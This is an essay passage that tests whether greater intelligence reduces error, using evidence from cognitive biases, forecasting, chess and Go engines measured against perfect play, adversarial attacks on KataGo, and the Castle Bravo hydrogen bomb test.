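RAND's review describes a similar result in a task closer to finding mistakes, in which three-person teams of newly trained signallers had to find and repair faults in a communication system. Teams whose average score was in the middle of category I had a 66% chance of finding three or more faults, compared with 9% for teams in the middle of category IV. Even the top teams had only a 29% chance of finding four or more.

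### Familiar hazards and the people they hurt

The simulator results and the accident records both support Bostrom's claim for familiar tasks. Patriot crews train for air battles, and people grow up knowing that roads, fires and deep water are dangerous. People also learn from near misses where the danger is, and a clever person may simply learn faster. An agent using a new technology may get no such practice before the first serious accident.

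Errors in real air defence can also hurt people other than the operator. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them successful ones against ballistic missiles. In the other two, they mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew. It isn't clear that operators with higher scores would have held their fire.

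In the Swedish and Scottish records, the person who makes the mistake is usually the one harmed, which gives a clever person a strong reason to be careful. The records also include passengers killed by someone else's driving, and they leave out drivers who kill a pedestrian but are unhurt themselves.

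## Reasoning errors that intelligent people still make

Accidents can result from drink, poor health or dangerous jobs as well as bad judgement. Psychologists can study judgement separately by giving people problems with a known right answer and recording who gets them wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started this line of research in the early 1970s, and psychologists have since described many biases, or systematic errors, that most people share. If Bostrom is right, people who score higher on ability tests should be less prone to these biases. They are less prone to some, but for many of the best-known biases there is no visible difference between high and low scorers.

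### Which biases weaken with ability

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, ran seven studies and found many biases uncorrelated with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, they found four biases that people with higher cognitive ability tended to avoid. The table explains those four and some of the others.

| Bias | What people do | Weaker in abler people? |
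|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Let an irrelevant number pull their estimate towards it | No |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same facts come in different words | No |
| Conjunction effect | Rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone | No |
| Sunk cost | Carry on with a failing plan because they have already paid for it | No |
| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by how it happened to turn out | No |
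| Myside bias | Weigh evidence in favour of what they already think | No |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guess "red" 70% of the time when a light is red 70% of the time, instead of always | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |
| Matching bias | Test a rule only on the cases that the rule mentions | Yes |

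Some of these errors substantially reduce accuracy. If red comes up 70% of the time, someone who always guesses "red" is right 70% of the time, but someone who matches the probabilities, guessing "red" 70% of the time, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Even where intelligence helps, it doesn't help much. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) put the correlations between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the more intelligent one will do better on the task about 56% of the time at a correlation of 0.20, and about 61% of the time at 0.35. Chance alone would give 50%.

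These figures may be too low for the whole population, because much of the research used university students, whose test scores vary less than other people's. If students' scores are two-thirds as spread out as everyone's, a correlation of 0.30 among students corresponds to about 0.43 in the population, though a true correlation of zero would stay at zero. Stanovich and West say that even after such corrections, the link leaves room for large discrepancies between intelligence and rationality.

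Stanovich and West say that framing, anchoring, base-rate neglect and several other classic biases are quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. A bright person who reads both that an operation has a 90% survival rate and that it has a 10% death rate may notice that the two statements are equivalent and answer consistently, but someone who reads only one can't make that comparison. Most real decisions are like the single-version experiments, since patients seldom hear both descriptions, so those experiments are probably more relevant to accidents.

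The evidence on myside bias is especially clear. Stanovich and West's group asked a very large sample of university students about 15 policy issues on which people's opinions influenced their beliefs about the facts. For example, people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made the United States safer from terrorists. When the researchers split the students into two halves by ability, the bias was no smaller in the higher-ability half on any of the 15 issues.

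Torres's claim that intelligence has no strong connection to avoiding error looks right for this group of biases. The name "orthogonality thesis of fallibility", which implies a stronger claim, also fits this group but not the other.

### Noticing, knowing and overriding

To explain why cognitive ability helps with some biases and not others, Stanovich and West proposed that a person who faces a tempting wrong answer must notice that the problem needs thought, know the rule that solves it, and override the answer that first came to mind.

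A well-known puzzle shows how people can fail even when they know the rule. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The correct answer is 5p. Stanovich and West report that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10p. The students could do the sum, but many didn't suspect that they needed to. The error is also systematic, so averaging many students' answers would not remove it.

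Other errors come from a missing rule. Stanovich and West give this example:

- A virus infects 1 person in 1,000.
- A test always detects the virus in people who have it.
- The test also wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it.
- A person picked at random tests positive. How likely is it that they are infected?

The correct answer is about 2%, but the most common answer is 95%. If 1,000 people are tested, one has the virus and tests positive. Of the other 999, about 50 also test positive (0.05 × 999 ≈ 50). So only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive is infected. People who answer 95% have ignored the base rate, which is how common the virus is.

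Doctors and nurses often get this wrong too. An officer watching a missile-warning screen has to make the same calculation, with much higher stakes. If real attacks are far rarer than equipment faults, most alarms will be false even when the equipment is very good.

Ability does seem to help people use the right rule here. *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998) reports two experiments, with over 900 people, on who paid attention to the false-positive rate. This rate, 5% in this example, is P(D/~H), the probability of seeing the data if the hypothesis is false. People who saw that it was relevant and adjusted their estimate correctly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. They were also better at other kinds of reasoning and less swayed by what they already believed.

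In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich divides reasoning errors into two kinds. Some come from gaps or faults in "mindware", his word for learned rules and knowledge. The rest come from miserly processing, the habit of spending as little mental effort as possible. Intelligence tests measure little of this habit, because the test setting makes it clear to everyone that they need to think hard. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a handbook chapter, builds the same distinction into a model of the mind in which intelligence and rationality have different places and so correlate imperfectly.

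Some intelligent people, however, may not need to override a wrong first answer, because the statistical answer occurs to them first. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* describes an experiment in which 224 people answered questions that set a stereotype against a base rate, half of them under a strict deadline. With or without the deadline, people with high cognitive capacity did better when they had to answer from the statistics than when they had to answer from the stereotype, while people with low capacity showed the reverse pattern. Overriding a first answer takes time, so if the high-capacity group had relied on it, the deadline should have hurt their performance.

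A superintelligence would presumably know every rule in the statistics textbooks, and with enough practice the right rule might become its first response. It would also lack one of our reasons for avoiding careful thinking, which is that it tires us. But it would still use electricity and expensive chips, so its operators would have some reason to let it answer quickly when a question looks easy, which is dangerous if the question is actually hard.

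### Clever people and the bias blind spot

Someone who knows they are prone to a bias can ask a colleague to check their work. Most people, however, think they are less biased than others, a belief psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether this blind spot shrinks with "cognitive sophistication", which they measured partly with scales of how much people enjoy thinking and how open-mindedly they think.

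People who scored higher on these measures had larger blind spots. West and his colleagues also tested people on the biases themselves, and performance was generally unrelated to either sophistication or the size of the blind spot. The more sophisticated people therefore had little reason to think they were less biased than everyone else.

West and his colleagues presented the blind spot as an exception. They wrote that most biases in the literature are either weaker in more able people or unrelated to ability. Jonah Lehrer's *New Yorker* article on the result, "Why smart people are stupid", exaggerated it by giving the impression that intelligent people are more prone to biases in general.

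Even so, the study is an awkward exception for Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to be better at recognising when it needs precautions. The study concerns a closely related ability, since an agent that underrates its own fallibility has less reason to build in checks. But the evidence is about how people compare themselves with other people, and an AI with a record of its past errors could compare its confidence with that record instead.

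### Tests that add up many tasks

The best evidence against Stanovich and West's early results comes from better measurement, and they produced some of it themselves. A single puzzle is a poor measure of how rational a person is, because the person may have seen it before or may misread it. Such chance effects weaken any correlation, but they partly cancel out when researchers combine scores from many tasks.

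The effect can be large. Suppose that ten tasks each correlate 0.30 with intelligence and 0.20 with one another. The correlation between intelligence and the total score is then:

(10 × 0.30) / √(10 + 90 × 0.20) = 3 / √28 ≈ 0.57

The 90 is the number of ordered pairs among ten tasks. Each task alone looks only weakly related to intelligence, but the total across all ten is strongly related. If two people were picked at random, the more intelligent one would have the higher total about 69% of the time.

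In 2014 Stanovich and West were still building a full test of this kind. They wanted it to cover the process of thinking, such as resisting low-effort answers, as well as relevant knowledge and harmful beliefs, such as belief in astrology. They published the test with Maggie Toplak in a 2016 book, *The Rationality Quotient*. *Are you thinking?*, a notice by the International Society for Intelligence Research, recommended the book for studying when people reason and when they fall back on defaults, whereas ability research studies how well they reason at their best. Even so, scores on the whole test correlated strongly with intelligence, much more strongly than the correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 for separate tasks would suggest.

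In *Understanding the Relationship Between Rationality and Intelligence* (2021, published in a journal in 2023), Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues gave 331 people several rationality tests and several intelligence tests. They estimated what the tests of each kind had in common, and how closely these two "latent variables" were related. This method gives a fairer estimate than comparing raw scores because the random errors in any one test drop out. They too found a strong correlation, although it was well short of perfect.

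The strong correlation is perhaps not surprising. Burgoyne and colleagues point out that fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, and that most rationality tests consist of problems the person has not seen before. This overlap makes the correlation slightly weaker evidence that intelligence prevents mistakes in ordinary life, where people have to notice for themselves that there is a problem to solve.

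Intelligence can also correlate strongly with total scores on tests of reasoning errors without correlating with a particular bias. A person with a very high total might be as easily swayed by an anchor as anyone else. The total is probably what matters for everyday decisions, and it supports Bostrom's view, but a single bias could be enough to cause a rare catastrophe, however high the agent's total.

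### Whether numerate people distort political evidence

Intelligence may even make some errors worse, because a clever person who wants to believe something may be better at finding reasons for it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by presenting the same data under two different descriptions.

The public keeps arguing about risks on which there is plenty of good evidence. One possible explanation is that people don't understand science well enough, in which case people who are good with numbers should agree with one another more. Another is that people use their reasoning to protect the beliefs of their political group, in which case people who are good with numbers might disagree more.

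The participants first took a test of numeracy, the ability and disposition to use quantitative information. They then had to judge from a small table of results whether a treatment worked. In one version the table described a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. The figures here are invented, but the problem has the same form:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 200 | 100 |
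| Patients who did not | 80 | 20 |

Two-thirds of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 80% of those who didn't, so the patients did better without it. Someone who looks only at the largest number, 200, instead of comparing these proportions can easily make the mistake of concluding that the cream works.

In the other version, the same numbers described cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. The arithmetic was the same in every version, but Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured gun control and sometimes counted against it.

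On the skin cream problem, the most numerate participants did substantially better than the less numerate. On the gun control problem, answers were less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was wider among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people were using their ability selectively. In their view, numerate people accept the tempting answer if they like it, but if they dislike it they do the full calculation and find that it is wrong.

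The experiment looks like strong evidence for Torres, since it would mean that on some subjects more ability produces more error, but it cannot easily distinguish a wish to protect one's group from an ordinary prior belief. Someone who has long believed, perhaps on good evidence, that gun control reduces crime has some reason to check a table that appears to show the opposite, just as people reasonably check a surprising bank statement more carefully than an expected one.

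The statistics are also fragile. To show that numeracy widens the political split, researchers must compare the gap between left and right among numerate people with the gap among less numerate people, separately for tables that favour each side. Each group contains only a fraction of the sample, so chance can easily create or hide a difference.

Later results have been mixed, and the largest tests have not supported the claim. One replication with a large online sample produced results similar to the original. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and used a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect, but they did not find it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative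 random sample of Americans. Most of the early work also concerned only gun control in the United States, according to Connor, Sullivan and colleagues.

The claim that numerate people distort political evidence more than others do is currently too doubtful to support an argument about superintelligence. But the failed replications don't show that numerate people are less partisan. Together with the 15 policy questions, they suggest that ability neither eliminates myside bias nor makes it much worse.

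### What the best forecasters do better

Laboratory puzzles are short and artificial. Forecasting tournaments are closer to the judgements that governments and companies act on, because the questions are real and nobody knows the answers yet. The best-known data come from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence agencies and asked them to estimate the probability of geopolitical events. It called its top performers superforecasters.

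The superforecasters were bright, but few were geniuses. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers, gives the scores in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner. The ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and the superforecasters scored higher than about 80%. On an IQ scale, those positions are about 108 and 113. If the correlations above are any guide, a five-point gap is too small to explain much of the difference in accuracy by itself.

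*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model of where the rest comes from. A forecaster can go wrong in three ways. Suppose the best available evidence supports a probability of 70% for some events and 30% for others. We score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better.

- A perfect forecaster says 70% and 30% and averages 0.21, because even the best forecast can't remove chance.
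- A biased forecaster is always ten points too high. She says 80% and 40%, and averages 0.22.
- A noisy forecaster is right on average, but each answer is 20 points too high or too low at random. He averages 0.25.
- A forecaster without information can't tell the two kinds of event apart. She says 50% every time and also averages 0.25.

The last two forecasters score the same, but the noisy one needs a steadier method and the other needs to learn more about the world.

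The superforecasters had less noise, less bias and better information, and the lower noise helped them most, according to *Want better forecasting?*, a summary by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Mellers and Satopää told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that noise was a much bigger factor than they had expected. Slides from INSEAD (2023), the business school where Satopää teaches, show that bias mattered more early on and information mattered more as an event approached, while reducing noise was important throughout.

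The project also tried to improve ordinary forecasters by training some in probability, putting some in teams, and grouping the best performers together. According to INSEAD's slides, training helped almost entirely by reducing noise, which was not what the designers had intended. Teamwork and grouping affected bias, noise and information. A course in probability doesn't raise anyone's IQ by much, so the trained forecasters became more accurate without becoming much more intelligent. Discipline seems to reduce errors in a way that is partly separate from intelligence. This supports Torres's view that intelligence alone isn't enough, but an AI's developers could make it disciplined too.

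Noise is the easiest of the three for a machine to reduce, because it can forecast the same event many times and average the results. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging across human forecasters works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and drew more information from the group. Averaging the forecasts of many copies of one AI would not remove the biases they share. Researchers have since divided the errors of language models in a similar way.

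## Mistakes by strong players and programs in chess and Go

Mistakes are easier to identify in chess than in forecasting, where chance sometimes makes even a perfect forecaster look wrong. From any chess position, best play by both sides leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Computers have worked out which for every position with only a few pieces, and the results are stored in endgame tablebases. A move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. These are errors in the sense used here, because a player who wants to win would have moved differently after looking in the tablebase.

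Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from positions where the game is over. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is a draw if no move wins but at least one draws, and otherwise it is a loss. Repeating this step eventually classifies every position. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that tablebases are complete for up to seven pieces and that work on eight is under way.

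### How much skill helps human players

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a six-piece tablebase to score moves from two collections of chess games. One had about 200 million amateur games from a free internet server, mostly played with three minutes per player for the whole game. The other had about a million games from international tournaments between the world's strongest players. The paper excluded positions in which the player to move was already lost, since no move could make the result worse. This left 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 tournament moves.

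They measured difficulty by "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are mistakes. If a player has ten legal moves and six of them throw away a win, the blunder potential is 0.6, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen move would be a mistake.

A simple model fits the results fairly well. Suppose that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular mistake. If the blunder potential is β, the chance of a mistake is β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β). The best fit was *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these error rates:

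| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

In equally dangerous positions, the amateurs make mistakes roughly four to seven times as often as the tournament players. But going from the safest row to the most dangerous one multiplies the amateurs' error rate by more than 13. The games themselves show the same thing. Players with a rating of 2700, who are among the best in the world, made mistakes more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players with a rating of 1200 did at 0.3. (The Elo rating rises and falls with a player's results, and most amateurs are between 1000 and 2000.)

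Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual mistakes. They used a sample in which half the moves were mistakes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on the difficulty of the position alone were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve the predictions. When they instead compared players facing the same position, predictions based on ratings were right 62% of the time.

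These percentages understate the importance of skill. They describe a single move, and small differences add up over a game. A player who errs on 2% of moves has a 55% chance of making at least one mistake in 40 moves, while one who errs on 4% has an 80% chance. The percentages also depend on the sample, and ratings would have predicted mistakes better if the players had ranged from complete beginners to world champions.

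The study supports Bostrom when tasks are equally hard, because stronger players made fewer mistakes, by about the same proportion, at every level of danger. It also shows that harder tasks can easily cancel this advantage, as they do for the surgeon who accepts the cases her colleagues refuse.

### Positions in which stronger players do worse

Some endgame positions came up thousands of times in the amateur games, so Anderson and colleagues could compare how players of different strength handled the same position. In several of these positions, rating made no difference to the error rate, and in several others, stronger players made mistakes more often than weaker ones.

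In each example that Anderson and colleagues show, the player to move could force a win and could do no worse than draw, whatever happened next. This rules out the explanation that the player gave up a theoretical win on purpose, as a strong player might, to reach a position that the opponent would find confusing. Doing so would have gained nothing.

The researchers don't offer another explanation. Stronger players may have learned rules of thumb that work in most similar positions but fail in these. For example, a player who knows that the king should usually go in front of its pawn may move the king in a rare position where the pawn has to run at once. A weaker player who has never heard of the rule may push the pawn. Chance could also explain some of these cases, since the researchers searched many positions for unusual patterns. These positions are exceptions, and the overall error rate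 falls smoothly as ratings rise.

The error rate falls more slowly near the top, partly because it can't go below zero. The Swedish records similarly included too few very bright men to show whether the benefit of a higher IQ fades. In chess, programs extend the scale well beyond the best humans.

### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network learned by playing against itself. Given a position, the network estimates how likely each move is to be the best one and how likely the player is to win. Leela can choose a move from these estimates alone, or it can first search, trying out sequences of moves and using the estimates to decide which to explore further.

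Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested two versions of Leela on nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces. They used every position in which the player had something to lose, more than 20 million. The weak version, from early in training, was rated 1717. The strong version was rated 3062, though this rating came from games between versions of Leela and isn't exactly comparable with a human rating. In a thesis on the same project, Haque (2021) added a random sample of 830,716 positions from a harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The table gives the percentage of positions in which Leela made a mistake. The weak version's rates are calculated from the published counts.

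| Version of Leela | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no search | 1.05 | 9.99 | not tested |
| Weak, 1,600 steps of search | 0 | 0.39 | not tested |
| Strong, no search | 0.0092 | 0.2306 | 1.8573 |
| Strong, 400 steps | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0857 |
| Strong, 1,600 steps | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0278 |

This is some of the best evidence for Bostrom's claim, because both versions were tested on the same positions. On the four-piece endings, further training reduced mistakes by a factor of 43, and adding 1,600 steps of search reduced them by another factor of more than 500, to 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions.

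The mistake rate rises steeply with difficulty, as it does for people. The five-piece ending produced more than 60 times as many mistakes per position as the four-piece endings, although Haque chose it partly because it was hard. A full game starts with 32 pieces, and nobody can tell for certain whether most of its moves are mistakes. Programs like Leela must still make mistakes in full games, because White and Black both sometimes win when such a program plays itself. With perfect play, either the same side would win every game or every game would be a draw.

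*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) later tested newer versions of Leela and its main rival, Stockfish. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%. The study used a different mix of endings and set both programs to a rating of 2850, so these higher rates don't mean the programs had become worse. Mistakes fell sharply in the four endings where the study added 400 steps of search.

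Some of the remaining errors look strange to a human because they come in positions that people would not find difficult. With a king, queen and rook against a king and a single pawn, Stockfish without search made mistakes in only about 0.26% of winning positions, but 87% of those mistakes came when it was attacking the pawn. Human players rarely miss the chance to take that pawn and leave the opponent with a bare king.

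Searching for longer can also make a decision worse. In one of Haque's five-piece positions, White has five legal moves, of which two win and three draw. Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 steps of search. From 37 to 80,187 steps it chose a drawing move, then switched to the other winning move. The search averages the network's estimates of the positions it reaches. If the network overestimates a whole family of positions, exploring more of them keeps the wrong move's score high. Because this error is systematic, averaging doesn't remove it until the search reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

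Even a much longer search can fail in unusual positions. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle in which the winning side has to sacrifice pieces while already behind. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the forced checkmate, and gave its preferred move a 5.9% chance of winning. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela also missed a forced checkmate in five moves in a real game against Stockfish 12, and that a conventional chess search would typically find such a checkmate almost instantly.

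### The opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The board fills up during play, so nobody can build tablebases for Go as they do for chess. But an exact solver exists for certain endgame puzzles that split into small, independent battles.

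Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used this solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. On 22 difficult puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo with a short search found a correct move 73.6% of the time. As the search was lengthened, up to a thousandfold, this figure rose and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo never chose that move and put its chance of winning below 40% for every move it considered. On an easier set of positions, it held a winning position against the solver 90.8% of the time. Mathematicians composed these puzzles, so the results exaggerate how often KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary play.

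Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a more serious weakness in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their first opponent got KataGo to end the game too early, which a simple rule prevented. Their second won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was searching long enough to be much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the second opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

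The opponent is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the opponent then surrounds and captures. KataGo misjudges whether circular groups are safe. Its estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

People can learn the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. Because the programs share this weakness, using one to check another's moves might not catch the mistake.

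Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original attack soon stopped working almost completely. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the repaired program, and the opponent won 47% of games by using a slightly different ring.

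Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **More training on known rings.** A newly trained attacker won 56% of games against the KataGo version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It beat the version of December 2023 in 91% of games with a shorter search.
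- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker won 81% of games against it when its search was short, after using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. The attacker from the final round won 42% of games even against a very long search.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. Attackers beat it with rings as well.

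The failure of the third defence suggests that the original type of network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent who builds such rings, so it can learn a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails against an opponent who does.

The rings vary in size and in the pattern of stones inside them, but people find each variant about equally easy to handle, and a few sentences of advice are enough to teach a novice the defence. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could handle the variants it had trained on but didn't reliably apply what it had learned to new ones.

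This still seems to be the case. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the original result, in which the attacker won more than 97% of games, as an example of how fragile such programs are. No later study appears to report a version of KataGo that withstands newly trained attackers, although its developers may have made progress without publishing a study.

### A low average and rare gross errors

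KataGo plays better than any human in almost every game, and its average error rate is very low. But in one unfamiliar kind of position it makes gross errors most of the time, and loses in a way that an amateur would avoid. Other systems, including language-model agents on long tasks, may have the same combination of a low average error rate and frequent gross errors in unfamiliar situations.

An average error rate can't reveal this kind of weakness. Suppose a program makes a mistake in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary decisions, but in 9 of every 10 decisions of an unfamiliar kind that comes up once in a million. Its overall error rate is 1.009 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 without the weakness. A test of a million random decisions would turn up about 100 ordinary mistakes and probably one of the unfamiliar kind, which a tester could easily overlook. If that one mistake is the kind that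 causes a catastrophe, the average is a poor measure of the risk.

KataGo avoids most human mistakes but makes some that humans don't. This supports Torres more than the rest of the chess and Go evidence does, because Bostrom's claim is easiest to believe if a more capable agent makes only some of a less capable agent's mistakes and no new ones.

Bostrom could reply that exposing the weakness took a deliberate attack. An accident has no attacker, and the rings apparently caused no trouble that anyone noticed in several years of normal play. This is a good reply for an agent that does familiar work, but a weaker one for an agent that works with new technology, which creates unfamiliar situations without anyone intending to. Leela also missed forced checkmates and chose drawing moves in won positions without an opponent trained to exploit it.

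He could also say that KataGo is a narrow program that can't read a warning about rings, whereas a superintelligence could understand one and apply it to every variant, as people do. This seems right, but that ability only helps once someone has noticed the weakness, and an accident could be the first sign of it.

### What games leave out

Chess and Go differ from the situations in which a superintelligence might cause an accident, and the differences don't all point the same way.

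In chess and Go, both players know all the rules. A player may miscalculate, but won't lose because of a rule nobody had discovered. An engineer or a biologist can reason perfectly from what is known and still cause a disaster because of an unknown fact. More intelligence might help them discover that fact in advance, but we can't learn from game results how much it would help.

Losing a game also does no lasting harm. Players can start again after a loss, and programs like KataGo became strong by playing an enormous number of games against themselves. An agent can't learn to avoid an existential catastrophe by trial and error, and simulations or smaller accidents may not resemble a real catastrophe.

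On the other hand, a chess player has to move even when every option looks dangerous. Outside games, an agent can often wait, run a test, ask for advice or leave a risky project alone, so a cautious agent could have far fewer accidents than its error rate in games suggests. But it has to recognise that it might be wrong. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until it was about to lose, so it had no reason to be cautious.

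## Castle Bravo: expert error in a hydrogen bomb test

Unlike chess players, physicists sometimes have to act before they know all the rules. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers at the Los Alamos laboratory included some of the country's best physicists, but their model left out a nuclear reaction, so the explosion was two to four times as powerful as they had predicted.

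### The fuel and the missing reaction

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse. The easiest nuclei to fuse are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. An earlier American device, Ivy Mike, was tested in 1952. It used liquid deuterium and yielded 10.4 megatons, close to the 10 it was designed for. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) But Mike weighed 80,000 pounds, needed constant refrigeration and filled a three-storey building, according to *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). The military wanted a weapon that a bomber could carry.

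Bravo therefore tested a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, which makes its own tritium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium. The tritium then fuses with deuterium, releasing another neutron. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on dangerous physics experiments, reports that only 40% of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron, and the designers assumed it would contribute almost nothing.

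That assumption would have been fair for slow neutrons, but fusion produces very fast ones. A fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb gains tritium without losing a neutron. It can also knock a neutron out of the lithium-7, leaving lithium-6 and two free neutrons, the reaction that *The Black Hole Case* describes. The lithium-7, which made up 60% of the lithium and was supposed to be inert, therefore acted as fuel.

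*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons and the actual yield as 15. It attributes most of the energy to the neglected lithium-7. The same systematic error caused the next test in the series, Castle Romeo, to yield 11 megatons, about three times the predicted amount.

The designers did not fully trust their best estimate. On 18 February, at the request of the scientists running the test, they gave a maximum yield that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Kunkle and Ristvet say that 15 megatons was within this limit. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told the air crews to stay far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. Bostrom expects this kind of precaution from an intelligent agent. People can allow for an error without knowing its source,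 so the limit doesn't show that anyone suspected the lithium-7.

### Fallout on the inhabited islands

The task force did not take the same caution with the people living nearby. Fallout reached several inhabited islands within hours. The task force had to evacuate the atolls of Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, and one of its crew died. In May 1954 the Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to nuclear tests in the area. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes their petition, along with US decisions to delay the return to Rongelap because it was still unsafe.

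Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even if the scientists had been right about the lithium and the bomb had exploded at its design yield. The size of a mushroom cloud doesn't depend strongly on the yield. The cloud from Castle Union, a later test of about 7 megatons, rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles across after ten minutes, similar to Bravo's. Bravo also stood on a coral reef, because the scientists needed solid ground for the long pipes that carried light from the explosion to their instruments. The blast threw up pieces of reef, which fell back to earth quickly, carrying radioactive material.

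Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so they might have a reason to defend their predecessors. But this conclusion reflects badly on the planners, since it means the test would have harmed the islanders even if the bomb had worked as designed.

The planners had learned the wrong lesson from the earlier Mike test. Before that test they moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship, but afterwards they could find surprisingly little fallout, apparently because most of it had dispersed high in the atmosphere. Partly because of this one result, and partly because of budget cuts, they decided to avoid evacuations for the Castle tests if they could.

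Bravo involved at least two errors. The error about lithium made the explosion much larger than expected, but the error about fallout probably did more to endanger the islanders.

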